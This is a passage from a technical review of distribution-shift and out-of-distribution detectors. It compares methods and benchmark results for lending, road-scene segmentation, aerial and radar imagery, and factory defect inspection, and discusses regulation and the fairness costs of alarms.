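The average is over ID data, r is how much more common a case becomes after the shift, and ℓ is 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 otherwise. Cases the model gets right add nothing to the average, however much their frequency changes, but a detector can't identify those cases without labels.

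To test whether CALD responds to harm or to novelty, the researchers generated artificial two-dimensional data in which they could vary the two separately. Rotating the boundary between the classes made the model less accurate, while sliding the inputs along it made them unfamiliar without making the predictions wrong. They matched the size of the two changes in the features.

In the synthetic test, CALD's AUROC rose steadily from 0.5 to 1.0 as the harmful change grew. The AUROC stayed near chance when a harmless change shifted the inputs by 0.7 standard deviations, but CALD raised false alarms when the shift was 2.1 or 7.1 standard deviations. CALD therefore seems able to ignore small harmless changes but not large ones.

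In the real data, a stronger signal did not always mean a larger drop in accuracy. With TabPFN, the average anchor loss fell by 0.269 on the credit data, where accuracy dropped 2.8 points, but by only 0.069 on tissue images from a new hospital, where accuracy dropped 8.9 points. The synthetic sweep showed that the signal grows with harm within one controlled setting, but not that a stronger signal on one dataset means more harm than a weaker signal on another.

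As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues propose a second signal, the fall in confidence, which is the network's average confidence in the correct label on ID rows minus its average MSP on the new batch. If confidence matches accuracy on both, a fall from 0.85 to 0.80 implies that accuracy fell by about 5 points. The combined detector raises an alarm only when both signals pass their thresholds, so the second signal can remove false alarms but not add any. It could also suppress a correct alarm if the network is overconfident about the new applicants, as models often are on unfamiliar data.

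### Predicting where the model is wrong

Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan target harmful shifts more directly by training a second model to estimate the first model's errors. The estimates can be rough, because they only need to separate likely errors from unlikely ones. The researchers use labelled data to choose a threshold that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. They then apply the threshold to every new applicant's estimated error and track the share of applicants flagged.

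Suppose the second model correctly flags 8% of familiar applicants and wrongly flags another 2%. The monitor subtracts those 2 points from the share of new applicants flagged, allows for sampling error, and compares the result with the original 8%. If the allowances for sampling error total 3 points, the monitor raises an alarm when the model flags more than 13% of new applicants.

The method updates this comparison after each applicant. Checking this often would normally add false alarms, so Amoukou and colleagues use confidence bounds that remain valid however many checks are made. Their guarantee against false alarms assumes that wrong flags do not become more common after the shift. This assumption held only about half the time in their experiments, although the increase was often below 1 percentage point.

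The paper tests the method on four tabular datasets, including HELOC. What the paper calls synthetic shifts were created by removing part of the training data, such as 80% of the rows above the median of one feature, and then gradually reintroducing those rows. The natural shift test used Folktables rather than loan data. A model was trained in each state on data from 2014 and monitored in the other states from 2014 to 2018. The simpler method in the table tracks the average estimated error instead of the share of applicants flagged.

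| | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed splits, share flagged | 83% | 11% |
| Constructed splits, average error | 67% | 41% |
| Natural shifts, share flagged | 48% | 2% |
| Natural shifts, average error | 1% | 19% |

The same method did best on both constructed and natural shifts, so results on the constructed splits were enough to choose the right one. But they greatly overstated how often it would detect a natural shift. The simpler method detected two thirds of the harmful constructed shifts and almost none of the natural ones.

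This difference comes partly from how harm was defined. In the constructed splits, a shift counted as harmful if the same monitor would have raised an alarm when given the true errors, which excludes changes too small to detect. In the natural test, any rise in the error rate counted as harmful. This makes the natural shifts harder to detect and false alarms less likely, since few shifts count as harmless. The datasets also differ, and the overall averages do not show how well the method worked on HELOC.

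The study also adds to the evidence on Detectron, whose original tests included only harmful shifts. On health survey data, between 60% and 61% of Detectron's alarms were false in batches of 2,000 or more, compared with 2% to 4% for the new method. Detectron caught more of the harmful shifts, 98% against 74% in the largest batches. But it also raised an alarm in about two thirds of batches of 100 that contained no shift, although it was calibrated for 5% false alarms, so the set-up may have suited it badly.

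### Changes in the model's reasons

Another approach monitors how much each input contributes to the predictions. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) measures these contributions with Shapley values, which give each input a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. The detector is a classifier trained to distinguish the Shapley values of new rows from those of familiar rows. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the model is using its inputs much as it did before.

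In one synthetic experiment, the model adds two inputs. The first ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2, and then the ranges swap. The sums keep the same distribution, so a test on the predictions detects nothing, but the Shapley values change clearly. Another experiment changes an input that has no effect on the outcome. A test on the inputs detects the change, but the Shapley values stay the same. A lender would benefit from ignoring such changes, because application forms often contain fields that a model hardly uses.

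The swapped inputs also show a weakness of the detector, which flagged a harmless shift. The outcome still equals the sum plus noise, so the model is as accurate as before.

For the natural test, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on California census data from 2014 to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then compared the 2014 data with data from 2018. California differed least and Puerto Rico most, mainly in how citizenship status contributed to the predictions. This finding could help an analyst decide where to look, but it is harder to check than the synthetic result because nobody knows the true cause of the difference. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like others that don't use labels, misses changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

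None of these papers tests a detector on dated loan records. The bank marketing calls are dated but don't concern loans, and the credit-card shift is between education levels rather than years. A more direct test would be to train a model using only the repayments known by a certain date, run the detector on later applications, and measure the model's accuracy once those loans had matured.

### Rules for lending models

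The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine the training data for bias, keep logs, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after release. Lenders that use such systems must monitor them too, and must assess their effect on fundamental rights before first using them. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force.

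In the United States, bank supervisors rely on guidance rather than a comparable AI law. Since issuing the guidance known as SR 11-7 in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency have asked banks to validate models independently, monitor them in use, and compare predictions with actual outcomes. A detector can support the monitoring, but banks can't compare predictions with outcomes until they have repayment data. Neither the Act nor SR 11-7 specifically requires an OOD detector.

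### Who bears the cost of an alarm

The effect of an alarm depends on what the lender does next. If the lender asks staff to check the model, it pays for their time. If it sends flagged applications for manual review, the applicants wait longer, and some may lose a house or a car to another buyer. If it automatically refuses flagged applications, the applicants lose the loan. US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, and telling applicants that their data looked unusual would explain very little.

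A detector can have an acceptable overall alarm rate and still flag one group far more often than others. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority that is rare in the training data. The detector flags 30% of them and 2% of everyone else, for a total of 300 + 180 = 480 flags. The overall rate is only 4.8%, but members of the minority are 15 times as likely to be delayed by a flag.

The Adult Income results show how this could happen without any loss of accuracy. MSP, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and KNN all flagged every batch of women, although the model was 91.4% accurate for women and 82.0% accurate for men. A lender that responded by reviewing every application from a woman would delay them all because of a shift that had not made the model less accurate.

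But higher accuracy does not prove that the model serves women well. Nguyen and colleagues point out that fewer women in these records had high incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone is more often right for women. If only 10% of a group have high incomes, that rule is 90% accurate but wrong about every high earner. In lending, those could be the applicants who most clearly qualify. A lender should therefore record alarms, delays and refusals separately for each group. Once the loans mature, it should also record the share of good borrowers in each group whom the model had rated as bad risks. To measure that share fairly, it would have to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses on those who default.

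## Road scenes, satellite images and production lines

A car approaching an unfamiliar object has a few seconds at most to respond, which is too little time for a person to review the image. The software must also locate the object in the image, so it often uses semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. The detector then has to score every pixel too.

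### Pasted and real objects on the road

In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) ran the same detectors on street images with pasted objects and on images of real objects lying in the road. Their segmentation network was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from European cities. For the synthetic set, FS Static, they cut objects such as cats, sofas and aeroplanes out of other photographs and pasted them into Cityscapes images at random sizes and positions. They then adjusted the objects to match the look of the street images and added artificial fog to some scenes. For the natural set, FS Lost & Found, they relabelled 275 test images from an earlier road-hazard dataset shot with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes.

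They ranked detectors by average precision (AP), the share of flagged pixels that belong to an anomalous object, averaged over progressively looser thresholds. Random scores give an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which was 2.5% for the pasted objects and 0.3% for the much smaller real ones. AP tends to fall when anomalies are rarer, so we can compare the detectors' rankings between the two sets, but not their AP values.

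The table gives AP and FPR95 in percent. FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalous ones. The density scores come from a model of how common the network's features are in Cityscapes. One version flags a pixel only if its features are rare in every layer, and the other uses a weighted average of the layers' scores. The void-class and Dirichlet methods retrain the network, using Cityscapes pixels outside the known classes as examples of anomalous pixels.

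| | AP, pasted | AP, real | FPR95, pasted | FPR95, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 2.5 | 0.3 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| MSP | 12.9 | 1.8 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 44.0 | 3.5 | 20.2 | 30.0 |
| Density, rare in every layer | 62.1 | 4.3 | 17.4 | 47.2 |
| Density, weighted average | 57.2 | 4.7 | 13.4 | 24.4 |
| Dropout | 48.7 | 9.8 | 15.5 | 38.5 |
| Void class | 45.0 | 10.3 | 19.4 | 22.1 |
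| Dirichlet | 31.3 | 34.3 | 84.6 | 47.4 |

The ranking of scores on pasted objects only partly held on real ones. For the benchmark's eleven scores, the published figures give a rank correlation of 0.65 between AP on pasted and on real objects. The Dirichlet method had by far the highest AP on real objects but ranked seventh on pasted ones. A developer who chose by AP on pasted objects would have picked the density score that requires rarity in every layer, which had an AP of only 4.3% on real objects and one of the worst false-positive rates. Choosing by FPR95 would have worked better, because the weighted density score was best on pasted objects and second-best on real ones, but the rank correlation for FPR95 was only 0.52.

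Both metrics count pixels, so they don't quite measure what matters to a driver. A detector could miss every small object and still catch 95% of anomalous pixels, if those objects made up less than 5% of them.

Blum and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sets partly to object size and partly to the scenery. The real hazards were in small residential streets, industrial areas and car parks, which look unlike most of Cityscapes, and several detectors flagged the unfamiliar surroundings as well as the objects. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of pasting.

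A third set, FS Web, provides better evidence on that. It also uses Cityscapes backgrounds, but with new objects from the internet every three months. Between March and June 2019, the researchers improved the pasting by adding motion blur, depth blur and glow effects, and by changing how they adjusted the objects' colours. The density score that requires rarity in every layer fell from 78.9% to 41.9% AP, and nearest neighbours fell from 50.4% to 36.5%. The void-class method rose slightly, from 52.9% to 56.8%. The objects changed too, but the pattern suggests that feature-based detectors had partly been responding to traces of the editing.

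These scores are now dated, but *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-safety datasets, still includes Fishyscapes among the benchmarks it analyses.

### Simulated driving

A simulator can generate the whole scene as well as the strange object. *Consensus Synergizes with Memory* (2021) used Fishyscapes and StreetHazards, whose 1,500 test images with anomalies were all made in the driving simulator CARLA. Such images are easy to produce and come with exact labels, but they help in choosing a detector only if results on them carry over to real roads.

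Research on this question mostly concerns driving systems rather than OOD detectors. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They explain that a simulator can hide failures that occur on real roads, which creates false confidence, or produce failures that never occur there, which leads engineers to look for faults that exist only in the simulator. Earlier studies found that failures in simulation transferred only partly to physical vehicles, and that different simulators gave different results for the same driving system. Only 61 of the reviewed studies measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A simulator can therefore look realistic in a study that never checked whether the car behaved as it would on a real road.

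Synthetic data in a test set can lead a developer to reject the model that works best in real traffic. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) compares seven models that detect road users with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. Each was trained on a different mix of real and simulated recordings. On a validation set that was 47.1% simulated, the model trained mostly on real data did much worse than those trained on a balanced mix. On two entirely real test sets, performance rose steadily with the share of real training data.

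*SSP* (2026) compares driving models on matched physical, simulated and generated versions of the same events. The average scores were 0.325, 0.291 and 0.259, but the paper tested only two scenarios, and the order differed between them. The paper recommends generated scenes for large-scale screening and physical recordings for confirmation.

A model may give the same answer on a real scene and its synthetic copy but use different parts of the picture. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, using ten image generators and three fixed models, which predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small change that would move the model's output by a set amount, and mapped the pixels that had to change. They then compared each real image's map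 with that of its synthetic copy. Agreement between the outputs was at best weakly and inconsistently related to agreement between the maps.

The maps are noisy and depend on the search settings, and all the images came from one pair of datasets. Still, the finding is a reason for caution when testing feature-based detectors in simulation. If a model predicts the same steering angle for two scenes but uses different features, a detector that relies on those features may treat the scenes differently.

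Some evidence also favours simulation. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, describe a 2024 study in which simulated environments reproduced many of the performance trends from real object recognition tests. They add that such conclusions depend on how faithful the simulation is.

### How long detection takes from the air

A search-and-rescue drone needs a detector as fast as a car's, and often has less computing power to run it. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared three free monitoring tools on images of the ground taken from satellites, aircraft or drones. They trained classifiers on one dataset of aerial scenes and tested them on two others, AID and UCMerced, using only the classes that the datasets shared. A warning would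 have been useful, because the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 97.5% to 88.2% on AID and from 98.2% to 84.4% on UCMerced.

Two of the tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, run batch tests like those used to monitor hospital models. They compared windows of 16, 32 or 64 images with the training data. Detection generally improved with larger windows, but one test in Alibi-Detect flagged most windows of 16. One test in NannyML flagged few small windows. The paper's main results don't include false alarm rates on unshifted windows, so a test that raised alarms too readily would also look good.

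The third tool, PyTorch-OOD, scores images one at a time. On UCMerced, its six detectors had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. The Mahalanobis distance had the highest, at 0.773, but took 3.7 milliseconds per image. MSP took 0.25 milliseconds and had an AUROC of 0.724. The FPR95 was at least 83% for all six, meaning that a threshold that caught 95% of the shifted images would also flag at least 83% of the unshifted ones.

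The times Almansour and Tonguz published for batch tests cover only the computation. They left out the wait for a window to fill because it depends on how often the camera takes a picture. That wait can be much longer than the computation. If a drone takes two pictures a second and flies at 15 metres a second, a window of 64 images takes 32 seconds to fill, and the drone covers 480 metres in that time. If the scenery changes just after a window opens, about a minute passes before the drone completes a window containing only changed images, although the mixed window before it may already raise an alarm. A single-image score is ready almost at once but is much less reliable.

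The same statistical test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML, so a developer has to time the software as well as choose the method.

These images are unaltered, but the shift comes from comparing three separate collections, not from changes in one drone's conditions. Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that comparing whole datasets mixes several sources of variation. The collections differ in geography and in how their makers acquired the images, and an alarm doesn't reveal which difference caused it. The study also has no synthetic test, so it cannot show whether a developer would have chosen the same tool after testing with artificial haze or blur.

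### The same targets, simulated and measured

Paired images remove much of this ambiguity, because the content stays the same while the source changes. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, used 1,345 real radar images of ten kinds of target and a simulated copy of each, with the same arrangement of objects and the same sensor settings. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes recorded along a flight path. (The word "synthetic" in that name refers to the antenna, not to simulation.)

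They trained classifiers on simulated images with heavy added noise, which was meant to help the classifiers work on real images. They then applied the nearest-neighbour distance, with a threshold that flagged about 1% of the noisy training data. The table gives results for four of the 50 networks they trained.

| Network | Simulated, flagged | Simulated, accuracy | Real, flagged | Real, accuracy |
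|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 98% | 30% | 69% |
| B | 92% | 91% | 30% | 80% |
| C | 48% | 99% | 16% | 81% |
| D | 91% | 93% | 32% | 87% |

The detector flagged far more of the simulated images than of the real ones, although every network classified the simulated images more accurately. Noise in the training data probably explains this. Clean simulated images have smooth backgrounds, which were absent from that data, whereas the rougher backgrounds of real images may resemble the noisy training images.

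Rainey and colleagues conclude that OOD detection cannot serve as a proxy for a model's performance. This conclusion holds for the comparison between the two sets but is too strong for individual real images. Network A was wrong on 48% of the real images that the detector flagged and 24% of those it accepted, and the other three networks also made errors more often on flagged images. On simulated images, the flags were almost unrelated to network A's errors, and network B was right more often on flagged images than on accepted ones. A developer who tested only on simulated images would have concluded that the flags were useless for finding mistakes, even though they had some value on real images.

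### Dimmer light on a production line

In a factory, a camera photographs each product and a detector checks the image for defects. A change in lighting is harmless in itself, so the detector should ignore it, just as detectors tested on a full-spectrum benchmark should accept corrupted photographs of known classes.

In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) tested whether defect detectors ignore changes in how images are captured. They used pictures of five products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts, such as a compartment that holds two pushpins instead of one. Most of the detectors score an image, at least in part, by its distance from images of good products.

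They darkened test images by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrank them by 5%, 10% or 15% to imitate a camera that has moved back. Each test image received one of these six changes or none, at random. They then calculated AUROC separately for each changed condition and over the whole mixture. The table gives the results in percent.

| | Unchanged images | Each condition separately, average | All conditions mixed | Total loss, points |
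|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 29.6 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 85.6 | 62.3 | 34.1 |
| LogSAD | 89.2 | 77.5 | 73.9 | 15.3 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 9.7 |

CSAD and SALAD, the two best detectors on unchanged images, lost the most, and LogSAD overtook both. CSAD lost 29.6 points, 22.7 of them within the separate conditions, meaning it could no longer tell good products from defective ones even when all the images were equally dark. SALAD lost 34.1 points, 23.3 of them only when the conditions were mixed. It still ranked products fairly well within each condition, but its scores shifted when the condition changed.

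An invented example with six products shows the difference. A higher score means a more suspicious product, and the factory rejects anything above 4.

| | Good products | Defective products | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 | The three defective ones |
| Dim light, scores all move | 8, 9, 10 | 12, 13, 14 | All six |
| Dim light, scores overlap | 8, 10, 12 | 9, 11, 13 | All six |

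When dim light raises all the scores by 7, the AUROC in dim light is still 1, but the factory throws away every good product. Mixing the images from normal and dim light gives an AUROC of 0.75, because good products in dim light score higher than defective ones in normal light. With a separate threshold of 11 for dim light, the factory keeps every good product and rejects every defective one. When the scores of good and defective products in dim light overlap, the AUROC there is 0.67, and no threshold fully separates the two groups.

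A factory using SALAD could therefore measure the light and set a threshold for each level, which might raise the AUROC over the mixture from 62% to roughly 86%. Doing the same with CSAD would bring its AUROC only to about 75%, so a factory using CSAD would have to keep the lamp and camera as they were during training. A batch test could detect that the scores had shifted, but without labels it could not show which of the two failures had occurred.

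Efe and Temizel propose a detector that learns from artificial defects. A language model lists possible violations of a product's rules, an image editor adds them to pictures of good products, and a classifier learns to tell the edited pictures from the originals. The AUROC of a version trained without darkened or shrunken images fell only from 93.2% to 92.5% over the mixture. CSAD and SALAD did better on unchanged images, so they may still be better where conditions are tightly controlled.

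All of these shifts are synthetic, and Efe and Temizel make no claim about real ones. A failing lamp would also add sensor noise and leave some parts of the scene darker than others, which multiplying every pixel by 0.4 does not reproduce. When they shrank an image, they filled the border by repeating its edge pixels, and a detector might respond to that border rather than to the smaller product. The test also changed the lighting at random for every image, but real lighting tends to stay the same from one product to the next.

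A factory could run this test with real data more easily than most hospitals or lenders could. It could photograph a hundred good and defective products, dim the lamp, and photograph the same products again. The two sets would have the same content, like the paired radar images, but both would be real.
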